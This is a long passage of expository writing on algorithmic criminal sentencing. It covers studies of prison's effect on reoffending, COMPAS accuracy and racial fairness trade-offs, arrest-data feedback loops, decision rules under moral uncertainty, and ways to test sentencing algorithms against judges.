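Researchers can also use the random assignment of offenders to judges to learn how prison affects people. Suppose the court had divided the 1,000 offenders at random between two judges, so that each got 250 low-risk and 250 high-risk people.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 175 (35%) | 325 (65%) |
| Reoffended | 185 (37%) | 175 (35%) |

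We can estimate the effect of imprisonment without knowing who was high-risk. The strict judge jailed 150 more people and ended up with ten fewer reoffenders. Because chance gave the two judges the same mix of people, the extra imprisonment probably explains the difference. Dividing the ten fewer reoffenders by the 150 extra people jailed gives an effect of −6.7 percentage points. The raw comparison gave +16, so the new method at least gets the direction right.

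The 6.7 points is an average over people who would be jailed by one judge but not the other. In this example, they were 50 low-risk people, whose chance of reoffending was unaffected by prison, and 100 high-risk people, for whom prison cut it by ten points. The comparison doesn't measure prison's effect on offenders whom both judges would have jailed, or neither. We must also assume that the judges affect reoffending only through their use of prison, and that the strict judge would jail everyone the lenient one would.

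Norway assigns criminal cases to judges at random, and *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2020) used this random assignment to study 33,548 cases from 2005 to 2009. A judge near the strict end jailed about 54% of defendants, and one near the lenient end about 37%. In the raw figures, people who went to prison were 11.3 percentage points more likely to face a new charge within five years. Adjusting for everything in their records, including past crimes and work, reduced the gap to 5.2 points, but prison still looked harmful.

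Comparing judges reversed the result. Prison reduced the chance of a new charge by 29.3 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 9 to about 50 points, but that whole range is a reduction, while the raw figure was an increase. The reduction did not come only from keeping people locked up. Those sent to prison served about six months on average, and between the third and fifth years, when almost none of them were still inside for the original crime, the reduction was still about 25 points.

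People who had no job before their sentence accounted for the whole improvement. Prison reduced their chance of reoffending by 43 percentage points and raised their employment rate by 36. It had no significant effect on crime among people who already had jobs, but many of them lost those jobs. Norwegian prisons also spend heavily on training and rehabilitation, so the results are weak evidence about prisons that offer neither. The results may not hold for everyone in Norway, either. *Intergenerational Effects of Incarceration*, by the same four researchers, found that prison had no effect on reoffending among fathers and reduced their employment rate by 20 percentage points.

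Sentencing tables provide another natural experiment. North Carolina gives each offender points for past convictions, and the recommended sentence jumps at certain totals. A first-degree burglar with five points is 30 percentage points more likely to go to prison than one with four. The extra point can depend on something as trivial as whether a court dealt with two old misdemeanours in the same calendar week or in consecutive weeks. Offenders just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise much alike, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the sentence.

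Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?*, used several of these cut-offs. They found that a year in prison made people 44% less likely to return to prison within three years of being sentenced, 29% less likely within five years, and 21% less likely within eight. It reduced the chance of any new arrest by less, 13% over five years. This may be partly because people on probation can be sent to prison for breaking its rules without committing a new crime, in which case the figures for returning to prison would overstate how much a prison sentence reduces crime.

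Much of the benefit seems to come from people being locked up for part of the period. From the third to the eighth year after sentencing, people who were initially sent to prison offended at the same monthly rate as those who were not. Prison prevented some crimes while people were inside, but on average it appears not to have changed how often they offended afterwards.

The first year in prison also reduced reoffending about twice as much as the second or third. Rose and Shem-Tov calculate that for moderately serious crimes, such as robbery and theft, the state could halve the average sentence, jail nearly everyone convicted for at least three months, and lower the share of people who return to prison by up to 3.5 percentage points at no extra cost. An algorithm trained to reduce reoffending might well recommend this policy, which would send many people to prison who now get probation.

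Assigning sentences at random would be the cleanest test of their effects, but researchers have rarely had the chance to do it. The few American trials that Bhuller and colleagues cite mostly tested education and training after release. The effects were small or indistinguishable from zero.

### What the studies add up to

The results from Norway and North Carolina are among the more encouraging. The 2009 review *Imprisonment and Reoffending* concluded that prison either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it, but that the evidence was too weak to guide policy. Better studies have not changed that estimate much, according to Loeffler and Nagin's review, *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*. Most of the studies they reviewed, which used random assignment of judges or guideline cut-offs, found that prison after conviction has little effect on reoffending, while a smaller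 number found significant increases or decreases. Jail before trial looks more clearly harmful.

The studies probably conflict partly because prison has different effects in different places. Rose and Shem-Tov mention one study in which prison increased reoffending in Harris County, Texas, and another in which it reduced reoffending in three Ohio counties. Prisons and the alternatives to them vary, so a program trained on cases from Oslo could give damaging advice in Houston.

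More recent work measures a wider range of outcomes. Garin, Koustas and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Incarceration on Employment, Earnings, and Tax Filing*, used both kinds of natural experiment in North Carolina and Ohio, and found short-term drops in economic activity while people were in prison. Including outcomes such as earnings gives a fuller picture of what a sentence does, but someone must then decide how to weigh lost wages against prevented thefts.

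A sentencing algorithm also has to choose the length of a sentence, but most of the studies compare prison with no prison. Berger and Scheidegger (2022), in *Sentence Length and Recidivism*, reviewed the smaller body of research on length and found the effects too varied for any universal conclusion. On present evidence, outcome data might help a court choose between prison and a community order for a broad group of offenders in one country, but can't be used to determine whether Cole should serve 14 months or 20.

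### How well COMPAS predicts

Prediction is easier than estimating the effect of a sentence, and developers have worked on it for much longer, but with modest success. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests for 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida. If a medium or high score counts as a prediction of rearrest within two years, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 55% of the time.

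Dressel and Farid then asked whether ordinary people could do as well, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, including age, sex and criminal record. Individuals were right 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers for each defendant, the crowd was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

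A formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University had already matched COMPAS with a few rules about age, sex and previous convictions, short enough to fit on a business card.

COMPAS comes with a questionnaire of 137 items, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, its vendor, objects that most of these items assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. This fairly corrects the claim that COMPAS needs 137 facts to predict as well as a simpler model does with two, but it does not explain why a court should buy COMPAS instead of using the simpler model.

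*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, makes the stronger complaint that the online participants read only facts known to predict reoffending and learned after each answer whether they had been right. A judge has to pick out the relevant facts from a thick file and, as *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* notes, may never find out what happened to the people she sentenced.

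Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested whether this mattered. Under Dressel and Farid's conditions they got much the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked people to predict arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without feedback only 60%. Predicting no violent arrests at all would have scored about as well as COMPAS, but people did far worse because they greatly overestimated the danger, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were.

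Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and programs rank offenders by risk. In one group of people on probation, about 9% later went back to prison. When participants had detailed descriptions but no feedback, the half they rated riskiest included 58% of those who went back, hardly better than a random half. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, a widely used tool, included 74%, and for a simple model that Lin and colleagues built, the figure was 80%. So Dressel and Farid's result seems to hold only under conditions unusually favorable to people, although these experiments didn't test judges.

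### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

ProPublica's analysis is better known for its findings about race. The percentages here come from its counts, with medium and high scores grouped as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those scored higher risk, rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not rearrested, scored higher risk | 45% | 23% |
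| Of those rearrested, scored low risk | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score, and ProPublica considered this evidence of bias. Defenders of the tool pointed to the second row, which shows that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, a property called calibration. A court therefore had no reason to interpret the score differently for a Black defendant.

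Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate) and *PPV* the share of higher-risk scores that prove correct. *FNR* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and *FPR* the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

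The formula follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 40%. Suppose also that in both groups the tool flags 70% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 350 are 60% of everyone flagged, so it must have wrongly flagged about 233 of the 500 people who didn't reoffend, or 47%. In the second group, it flags 280 of the 400 reoffenders, and so wrongly flags about 187 of the other 600 people, or 31%.

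Better programming can't close this gap. If two groups have different base rates, a tool whose scores mean the same in both can't also have equal false alarm rates and equal miss rates across the groups, unless it never raises a false alarm. Its designers could bring the false alarm rates closer together by flagging Black defendants only at a higher score, but then two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their race. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) describes such trade-offs among kinds of fairness, and between fairness and accuracy.

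Human judgement has the same problem. Dressel and Farid's participants wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of white ones, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. For COMPAS, the figures on the same defendants were 40% and 25%. The formula applies to any method of sorting people into two groups, including a judge's intuition, though nobody can check that intuition without a record of the judge's predictions.

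A defendant wrongly judged high-risk at bail spends weeks or months in jail. Among defendants who were never going to reoffend, a sentencing algorithm that added time for risk would lengthen Black defendants' sentences more often, even if every score were perfectly calibrated.

### When the police supply the answers

The formula takes base rates as given, but the Broward County rates of 51% and 39% measure arrests, not crimes. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's observation that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. Arrest figures alone can't show how much of that difference comes from behaviour and how much from where police look for crime.

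Suppose that after prison, 100 burglars move to the north of a city and 100 to the south, and 40 in each group reoffend. The police patrol the north more heavily, so they catch 30 of the 40 there and 20 of the 40 in the south. A program trained on arrests will estimate the risk at 30% for the northern group and 20% for the southern group. These estimates will look perfectly calibrated when checked against arrest records, even though the true rate is 40% in both groups.

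The court may now order closer supervision for northerners because of their higher risk. Officers watching them more closely might catch 36 of the next 40 reoffenders. The recorded gap would then grow from 10 points to 16, although nobody's behaviour had changed, and a program retrained on the new records would recommend still more supervision in the north. Northerners would also build up longer criminal records, which would increase their risk scores and their sentences the next time.

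Studies of prison's effects also rely on police records. Bhuller and colleagues acknowledge that former prisoners in Norway might only have learned to avoid getting caught. They think this is unlikely because more of the former prisoners also had legitimate jobs, which leave less time for crime.

Designers could make the training data depend less on where officers patrol by predicting only crimes that victims usually report, such as robbery. But these crimes are rarer, so the program would have fewer examples to learn from. Of the 1,000 Broward defendants in the sample Lin and colleagues used, police rearrested 48% for any crime and only 11% for a violent one.

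A yes-or-no target also hides improvement. Doleac writes in *Encouraging Desistance from Crime* that half of people released from American prisons return within three years. She notes that many criminologists distinguish any reoffending from desistance, which is a gradual fall in how often or how seriously someone offends. If a man who burgled a house every week now shoplifts once a year, his sentence may have worked well, but a program with a yes-or-no target will count it as a failure.

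### What an outcome record leaves out

Two of the reasons for punishing Cole are to deter other people and to give him what he deserves. Even a perfect record of what he does after his release would not show whether his sentence did either.

Suppose a program halves the sentences for burglary because burglars reoffend at the same rate after a shorter sentence as after a longer one. Some people who had never burgled a house might now think it worth the risk. Their crimes would be recorded under their own names, with nothing to link them to Cole's shorter sentence. Assigning sentences at random wouldn't reveal the connection, because would-be burglars respond to the sentences burglars generally get, which are the same whichever sentence Cole receives.

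Researchers have to compare whole places or periods to detect deterrence. Rose and Shem-Tov mention studies of sudden changes in prison populations, which generally find that at least some kinds of crime rise when imprisonment falls. Without further evidence, researchers can't tell how much of that rise comes from weaker deterrence and how much from crimes by people who would otherwise have been in prison. These studies also provide only one observation per place or period, but a learning algorithm needs thousands.

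No later outcome shows whether an offender deserved his sentence. Cole could serve a longer sentence than he deserved and never offend again, or serve a fair one and burgle another house the week he gets out.

The Norwegian study shows that the sentence that best prevents reoffending can be very different from the one an offender deserves. A program trained to minimise reoffending in Norway would tend to jail an unemployed burglar and release one who had a job and committed the same crime, because prison reduced reoffending only among the unemployed. Few people would say that unemployment makes a burglar deserve prison. The program could also recommend no punishment for someone who killed an abusive father and posed no danger to anybody else. Its designers could forbid such results, but they would need a theory of desert to decide which ones.

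### Varying sentences in order to learn

The methods for measuring prison's effects all rely on similar people getting different sentences. An autonomous algorithm would remove most of those differences. If every burglar like Cole got 14 months, the records would soon contain thousands of results for 14 months and none for any other sentence, so nobody could tell whether 10 months would have worked as well.

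A program that always chose the sentence with the best record so far could also keep choosing the worse one. Suppose that 50% of burglars like Cole reoffend after prison and 45% after a community order. The program tries the community order on ten people, and by bad luck six of them reoffend. Six or more would reoffend in about a quarter of such groups. The program then goes back to prison sentences and never tries the community order again, so it never corrects the error.

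The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse to learn about it. A website can do this by showing visitors different headlines. A court would have to randomly assign about 1,600 burglars to prison and about 1,600 to the community order to have a good chance of detecting the five-point difference between the two sentences.

Many people would find drawing lots for sentences outrageous, because it deliberately gives different punishments for the same crime. Chance already affects sentencing to some extent, since a Norwegian defendant's likelihood of going to prison depends partly on which judge he gets. But each of those judges presumably believed that her sentence was right, whereas a court that drew lots would be imposing a sentence on Cole partly to learn how to sentence other people.

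As a compromise, a court could vary sentences only among those it already regards as proportionate. The effect of varying length would be hard to detect. If the court gave some burglars like Cole 13 months and others 15, reoffending might differ by a single percentage point, and detecting that would take about 39,000 burglars in each group. Varying the kind of sentence is more promising. The court could draw lots between a short prison term and a demanding community order that people had judged equally severe, and expect a difference large enough to measure.

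The court could instead set sentences from a table with steps, as North Carolina does, and compare people on either side of each step. Nobody's sentence would depend on a lottery, and every defendant could see the rule that applied to him. Some would still go to prison because of one extra point, while others with almost the same record stayed out. A program that raised sentences smoothly with each fact would treat those people more alike, but researchers would have no steps across which to compare them.

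## Turning rankings and outcome data into a single sentence

Suppose a court had assigned sentences by lot for long enough to learn that 30% of burglars like Cole reoffend after a short prison term and 36% after a demanding community order. It would still have to choose between the two sentences. An advisory program could show both percentages and leave the choice to the judge, but an autonomous program needs a rule for choosing.

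### From results to a decision

To apply such a rule, the program needs a list of the available sentences, the probability of each possible result of each sentence, and a value for each result (a number for how good or bad it would be). It also needs limits that no result may override, such as the statutory maximum. The program removes any sentence that breaks a limit. For each remaining sentence, it multiplies the probability of each result by its value and adds up the products. It then imposes the sentence with the highest total.

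Outcome data could supply the probabilities, though they are hard to estimate, and we might hope to get the values from human rankings. Suppose people agree that whether Cole reoffends matters most, and that either way they would rather he stayed out of prison. The table lists the four possible results from best to worst, with two sets of invented values that both fit this order.

| Result | First set of values | Second set of values |
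|---|---|---|
| Community order, no new crime | 1 | 1 |
| Prison, no new crime | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Community order, new crime | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Prison, new crime | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the community order | 0.676 | 0.658 |
| Total for prison | 0.63 | 0.686 |

With the first set of values, the community order scores 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.676 and prison scores 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.63, so Cole stays out of prison, whereas with the second set he goes to prison. Asking more people to rank the results would not help choose between the two sets, because both fit the ranking perfectly.

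If reoffending were no higher after a community order than after prison, the ranking would be enough, because the community order would be the better choice under any values consistent with the ranking. This may often be the case, since most of the better studies find that prison has little effect on reoffending. But someone who thinks Cole deserves prison would reject the ranking itself.

Otherwise the designers need the actual values, and one way to get them is to ask people to compare a certain result with a gamble. In the certain result, Cole goes to prison and never reoffends. In the gamble, he has a 90% chance of getting a community order and never reoffending, and a 10% chance of going to prison and reoffending anyway. Someone who finds the two equally good values the certain result at 0.9, while someone who would need the gamble's chance of success to be 98% values it at 0.98. Few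 people could reliably say which value is theirs, yet changing 0.9 to 0.98 in the first set of values would be enough to send Cole to prison.

An easier way to ask the same thing is to suppose that 30% of burglars reoffend after prison, and ask how high the reoffending rate after a community order could go before you would prefer prison. The first set of values implies an answer of about 41%, and the second about 33%. People can argue sensibly about whether keeping 100 burglars out of prison is worth three more reoffenders, or eleven. Their answer should depend on whether the new crimes are burglaries or shoplifting, so the designers would have to ask about many kinds of result.

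### Limits on the calculation

If ten years in prison were added to the list of sentences and would cut Cole's risk of reoffending to 5%, a program that valued only the prevention of crime would choose it. The sentence would be legal, since the maximum for burgling a home is fourteen years. The designers could have the program count Cole's suffering against a sentence, but a large enough benefit to other people would still outweigh that suffering.

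Many retributivists, who justify punishment by desert, want to rule out undeserved punishment rather than weigh it as one more harm. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* describes a retributivist who is willing to consider crime prevention when setting sentences, but won't punish people who don't deserve it to prevent crime. A program could apply her view by removing every sentence longer than Cole deserves before it weighs the rest.

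Someone must still decide whether the limit is absolute. If Cole deserves at most 21 months, an absolute limit forbids a 22nd month even if it would prevent a murder. If a large enough benefit can override the limit, the designers have to say how large, which requires weighing results again. Ryberg, in *Retributivism and the Proportionality Dilemma*, argues that absolute limits and some of the limits that benefits can outweigh have counter-intuitive implications. A judge can leave this question open until a case raises it, but the designers have to answer it in advance.

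### Writing the sentencing rules by hand

A legislature could avoid these calculations and write rules that set a sentence directly from the facts. Bagaric and Wolf propose this in *Sentencing by Computer*. A judge would settle any disputed facts, and the computer would then set the penalty, with no judicial discretion to change it.

One version of their program would apply existing law, starting with the federal Guidelines. Researchers would study about 150,000 recent federal cases to find how much weight judges typically give each factor, then run the program alongside the courts for a year and compare its sentences with the judges'. Insofar as its weights come from past sentences, it would have the same problems as copying judges.

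The other version would apply a reformed and much milder law. The table compares some of its starting penalties with the federal ranges that Bagaric and Wolf give.

| Offence | Federal range | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary of a home | 24–63 months | 0–6 months |
| Robbery with a weapon | 46–162 months | 2 years |
| Trafficking over 450 kg of cocaine | 235 months to life | 5 years |
| Rape | 97 months to life | 10 years |
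| First-degree murder | Life | 20 years |

Other facts raise or lower the penalty by a percentage. A record of serious sexual or violent crime can raise it by up to 50%, and a high degree of planning by up to 10%. A guilty plea can lower it by up to 25%, as can returning the property. Because the program needs a single figure for each factor, it would use half the maximum whenever the factor is present.

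If the program started from the middle of the range for burglary, Cole's sentence would start at three months. His earlier burglary would add nothing, since it was neither sexual nor violent, and his guilty plea would take off 12.5%. He would serve just over two and a half months instead of 14. He could calculate this himself before deciding how to plead.

Because the tables are so simple, a burglar who pleads guilty at the first hearing would get the same 12.5% off as one who holds out until the morning of his trial. The tables also don't specify how to combine the percentages. An offender who qualified for the eight largest reductions would get 107.5% off, a sentence below zero, if the programmer added them up, but would still serve 31% of the starting penalty if she applied them one after another.

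Bagaric and Wolf defend their low penalties partly by citing research suggesting that having some punishment deters people but making it harsher does not deter them more. They would generally reserve prison for serious sexual and violent offenders. They would set proportionate penalties by using research on wellbeing to measure how much a crime sets back the victim's interests, then setting back the offender's interests by the same amount.

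Requiring a punishment to harm the offender as much as the crime harmed the victim would supply the anchor that rankings of crimes lack. But no study of wellbeing can establish that the two harms should be equal. Someone could accept every measurement and still think that an offender should suffer half as much as his victim. The principle also needs an exception for an attempted murder that leaves the intended victim unhurt and unaware of it.

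Bagaric and Wolf say defenders of discretion rely on two unproven assumptions: that judges meet relevant facts no one could readily have foreseen, and that letting judges respond to these facts does more good than harm. The first assumption is fairly safe. Suppose a burglar finds the householder collapsed on the floor, calls an ambulance and stays with her until it comes. None of Bagaric and Wolf's factors fits him, and although the legislature could add one afterwards, it would be too late for his sentence. Their list does cover some unforeseen events. If Cole lost the use of his legs, for example, the program could shorten his term because prison would be unusually hard on him.

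### Thomsen's argument for letting the program decide

Thomsen also wants people to write the rules, and he argues for autonomous use as follows:

1. A properly designed program will come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. We have a moral reason to use the method that comes closest to the just sentence.
3. So we have a moral reason to use the program.
4. We ought to use whichever method the balance of reasons favours.
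5. If there is a reason in favour of a method and all else is equal, the balance of reasons favours it.
6. So, all else being equal, we ought to use a properly designed program.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the fourth and fifth are hard to deny. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which Thomsen defends against the objection that every crime is unique. He replies that most of what makes a crime unique, such as the offender's hair colour, has no bearing on the sentence. A theory of just sentencing determines which facts matter and how much. Once we have that theory, a computer can combine many facts more reliably than a person, who tends to take mental shortcuts.

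Whether the first premise is true depends on what "properly designed" means. If it means that the program outputs sentences that are just, the premise is almost true by definition, but it gives us no reason to think that anyone can build such a program. If it means the best program we could build now, the premise needs evidence. *Artificial Intelligence at Sentencing* argues that a fair comparison between algorithms and judges depends on a theory of how to distribute punishment, and that nobody has yet developed one far enough.

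Experts might label past sentences as just or unjust so that a program could learn from the labels. Thomsen thinks this would be pointless, because anyone able to apply the theory to past cases could program it directly. But people can often apply a rule that they can't state. Most English speakers can spot a grammatical mistake, for example, though few could write out the rules of grammar. If experienced judges recognise unfair sentences in the same way, their labels might contain something that no written theory yet includes.

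The word "closest" makes the second premise ambiguous, even for someone who believes in just sentences. If a judge is off by three months in every case, and a program is exactly right in nine cases out of ten but 30 months too harsh in the tenth, their average error is the same. Which of them comes closer depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one.

"All else being equal" allows for objections unrelated to accuracy. Thomsen answers several of them by arguing that the program would do no worse than a judge. For instance, it need not invade anyone's privacy, because it would use only facts that a judge already sees. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* instead compares humans and machines by how well they can reach a legitimate decision, and a method could be more accurate without being more legitimate.

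A moral sceptic would reject the whole argument because, on their view, no sentence is really just or unjust. Thomsen replies that, if so, nothing could be morally wrong with the program either. This leaves the sceptic with no moral objection to the program, but its designers still need to know which theory to put in it.

### When theories of punishment disagree

The designers could choose the theory they think most likely to be true. Thomsen objects with the example of a judge who gives a 55% chance to a theory that looks only at consequences and a 45% chance to a rival. One sentence is very slightly better than another according to the first theory, but morally horrendous according to the second. The judge would impose that sentence if she followed the theory she thinks more likely. Thomsen thinks she should choose the other sentence because it risks much less.

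He suggests doing the same in a program. The designers would write a separate model for each theory, and the program would combine the recommendations, giving more weight to the likelier theories. In his example, three theories have a 45%, 30% and 25% chance of being true, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days

The figure of 101 days is a compromise that none of the theories recommends. Whether it is a good compromise depends on the loss function, the rule that sets how bad an error of each size and direction is. The simple average is the best choice if the badness of an error grows with the square of its size, so that an error of 20 days is four times as bad as one of 10. Thomsen says that the average assumes every theory counts errors equally and in proportion to their size, but if each day of error is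 equally bad, the best choice is 135 days.

This is because, at 30 days, there is a 45% chance that the sentence is already right and an extra day would make it worse, and a 55% chance that an extra day would bring it closer to what is just. The program therefore keeps adding days until it reaches 135. It stops there because there is a 70% chance that each further day is one too many.

If each day too many counts as twice as bad as each day too few, the first extra day has an expected harm of 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 and an expected benefit of 0.55, so the program stops at 30 days. The 101 days is Thomsen's figure, and the other figures in this table come from recalculating his example.

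| How bad an error is | Best sentence |
|---|---|
| Grows with the square of the error | 101 days |
| The same, but doubled if the sentence is too long | 79 days |
| Each day of error is equally bad | 135 days |
| Each day too many is twice as bad as each day too few | 30 days |

The theories and their probabilities are the same in every row. If each additional day of error in a given direction is equally bad, the sentence can also jump, falling from 135 days to 30 once a day too many counts as more than about 1.22 times as bad as a day too few.

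Adding a theory can have a similar effect. Hanna (2023) notes that a few philosophers are abolitionists, who think the state should not punish at all. If their view is given a 10% chance and the other three are reduced in proportion, the weighted average drops only from 101 days to 91, but with equal costs per day the best sentence falls from 135 days to 30. Ryu and Sewell, in *Punishing to Send a Message*, defend another theory, which justifies punishment by the fitting message it expresses. The designers would have to decide which theories to include as well as how likely each one is.

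### Is a day too many worse than a day too few?

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they consider punishing an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. In *Punishment and Moral Risk*, Kolber (2018) argues that retributivists who accept this should be just as careful about their moral beliefs. By his count, they must believe at least nine things before they punish someone, including that people have free will, that this person committed the act and that the sentence is not disproportionate. If they were 95% sure of each, and the nine were independent, they would be only 63% sure that all nine were true.

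The nine beliefs probably aren't independent. Someone who is right that people have free will may be more likely to be right that they can deserve punishment. Depending on how the beliefs are related, the chance that all nine are true could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. But even modest doubt supports giving extra weight to undeserved days. In Thomsen's example, a retributivist would choose 30 days whether they thought an undeserved day was ten times as bad as a deserved day not served or only one and a half times as bad.

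Yost (2021) reaches a similar result in *Lowering the Boom* with a different argument. He argues that when several actions would achieve a legitimate aim, the state may take only the least invasive one. If 10 months and 14 months would both serve the purposes of punishing Cole, the court should choose 10.

People who justify punishment by its consequences have less reason to favour short sentences when in doubt, because too short a sentence may harm the offender's next victim, while too long a sentence harms the offender. Kolber thinks this risk on both sides makes them less vulnerable to moral doubt. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Consequentialism About Incarceration*, accepts Kolber's main criticisms of retributivism but replies that pure consequentialism has trouble with uncertainty too.

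A loss function also has to put these theories on a common scale. Under one theory, a day of error is a day of undeserved suffering, and under another it is a small change in the crime rate. Suppose each day of error counts three times as much under the theory that recommends 180 days as under the other two. If the theories are otherwise unchanged and excess days carry no extra weight, the best sentence rises from 135 days to 180. An absolute limit is even harder to include. If one theory treats any sentence over 30 days as infinitely bad, the recommended sentence will never exceed 30 days, however unlikely the designers think that theory is. Thomsen acknowledges that his approach faces serious theoretical difficulties, and points out that a judge who is unsure about punishment faces the same disagreement.

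### Who sets the values

Philosophers could list the theories and work out what each implies, but their training gives them no authority to decide how many months of a burglar's liberty a prevented burglary is worth. A judge has that authority in a single case, but whoever sets the values in an autonomous program decides for every case at once. In a democracy, the obvious candidate to set them is the legislature, perhaps guided by public opinion surveys.

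Some retributivists would go further and say a community's own conventions determine what criminals deserve. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Retributivism and Public Opinion*, rejects this view. He accepts that what someone deserves can depend on circumstances. For example, stealing a family's heating fuel might be worse in a hard winter. But it doesn't follow that the theft becomes worse because the public has come to favour longer sentences. If he is right, a survey can help make a program's values democratic without making them correct.

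Thomsen mainly worries that legislatures would write harsh programs and leave no judge to soften them. This worry rests on his view that punishment in many societies, though not all, has grown steadily harsher in recent decades, partly because politicians have appealed to an uninformed public's wish for severity. He concludes that although a well-designed program would in principle be better than judges, perhaps we should not try to build one.

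Bagaric and Wolf hope for the opposite. They think that changing how courts set sentences would prompt legislators to reconsider what sentences are for. They cite the American move from judicial discretion to sentencing tables, which did lead to such a rethink. But by their own account the move made sentences much harsher and was a key cause of mass imprisonment, so the precedent supports Thomsen better than it supports them.

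They also point to signs that the public mood has changed. In 2014, 59% of California's voters approved a measure that reduced penalties for minor drug and theft offences. This counts against the idea that voters always want harsher sentences, though a program has to last through shifts in mood in either direction.

An independent commission might resist pressure better than a legislature, but it would need some protection from the politicians who appoint it, and the American commission of the 1980s shows that experts can also produce harsh tables. If the values were published, a minister who wanted longer sentences would have to propose a visible change to a number, which opponents could attack. But the number might look too technical to attract attention. In Thomsen's example, someone could raise the sentence from 30 days to 135 by lowering the weight given to a day too many from 2 to 1.2,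 without proposing a longer sentence.

His objection also applies less to some courts than to others. Where the legislature has imposed mandatory minimum sentences, judges have little power to soften them, so a program would take less of that power away. Where judges still soften the law, the designers could keep that protection by letting a judge shorten the program's sentence but never lengthen it. Some of the old disparity would return, because lenient judges would use the power more often than strict ones, but a harsh judge could not make anyone serve longer than the program's sentence.

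## How to tell whether an algorithm sentences better than a judge

Suppose a court has chosen a program and tries it on Cole's case. The program gives him 10 months, and a judge who hasn't seen that figure gives him 14. Thomsen's argument for autonomous sentencing assumes that a good program will come closer to the just sentence than judges do, but neither Cole's file nor anything he does later will show which figure is closer. The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg has examined several tests a court might use instead, and he thinks none is good enough yet.

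### Accuracy and the cost of mistakes

Risk assessment tools seem easier to test, because a court can wait to see whom the police rearrest. The obvious rule is to prefer whichever tool or person predicts correctly more often.

In *Artificial Intelligence at Sentencing*, Ryberg rejects this rule by comparing risk tools with Covid tests. If a test wrongly reports an infection, someone stays at home for a few days, but if it misses one, an infected person may go out and infect others. We might reasonably prefer a test that makes more mistakes overall if it misses fewer infections.

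The same can happen with risk scores. The table compares two imaginary tools, each used on the same 1,000 offenders.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people flagged as high-risk | 100 | 220 |
| Reoffenders missed | 150 | 60 |
| Correct predictions | 75% | 72% |
| Total cost if both mistakes are equally bad | 250 | 280 |
| Total cost if missing a reoffender is twice as bad | 400 | 340 |

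Tool A is more accurate, but tool B is better if missing a reoffender is twice as bad as a false alarm. How bad each mistake is depends partly on what the court does with the score. If a high score leads to drug treatment, a false alarm wastes a place in a clinic. If a high score leads to another year in prison, a false alarm imprisons a man for an extra year when he would not have reoffended, and may make his sentence longer than he deserves. Missing a reoffender is also worse if he goes on to stab someone than if he steals a sandwich. Ryberg concludes that even a test of predictions depends on how severely people ought to be punished.

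This is true when each tool is better at avoiding one kind of mistake. A third tool that flagged only 90 harmless people and missed only 50 reoffenders would beat both A and B however we weighed the two kinds of mistake, as long as its mistakes were no more serious than theirs. Real improvements are often less clear-cut. In Noti and Chen's bail experiment, well-chosen advice led people to raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the defendants who broke their release terms.

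### Matching the judge

The simplest test for a sentencing algorithm is whether it gives the sentences that judges would have given. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the indistinguishability criterion. One algorithm is better than another by this criterion if more of its sentences match those of human judges, so the best possible algorithm would match them every time.

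Ryberg asks us to imagine a judge whose bias leads her to give an offender eight months instead of six. A program that gives him six months has done better than the judge, but if we test the program by comparing its sentences with hers, the difference counts as an error. Hospitals hope that software will read scans better than radiologists do, and Ryberg sees no reason to hope for less from a sentencing algorithm.

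The average of many judges' sentences would still contain any error that judges share, even if the test compared the program with that average instead of with one judge. Comparing the program with an unbiased judge would require us to know which influences on a judge are biases. The test still suits people who think courts already get sentences about right and only want the same sentences sooner.

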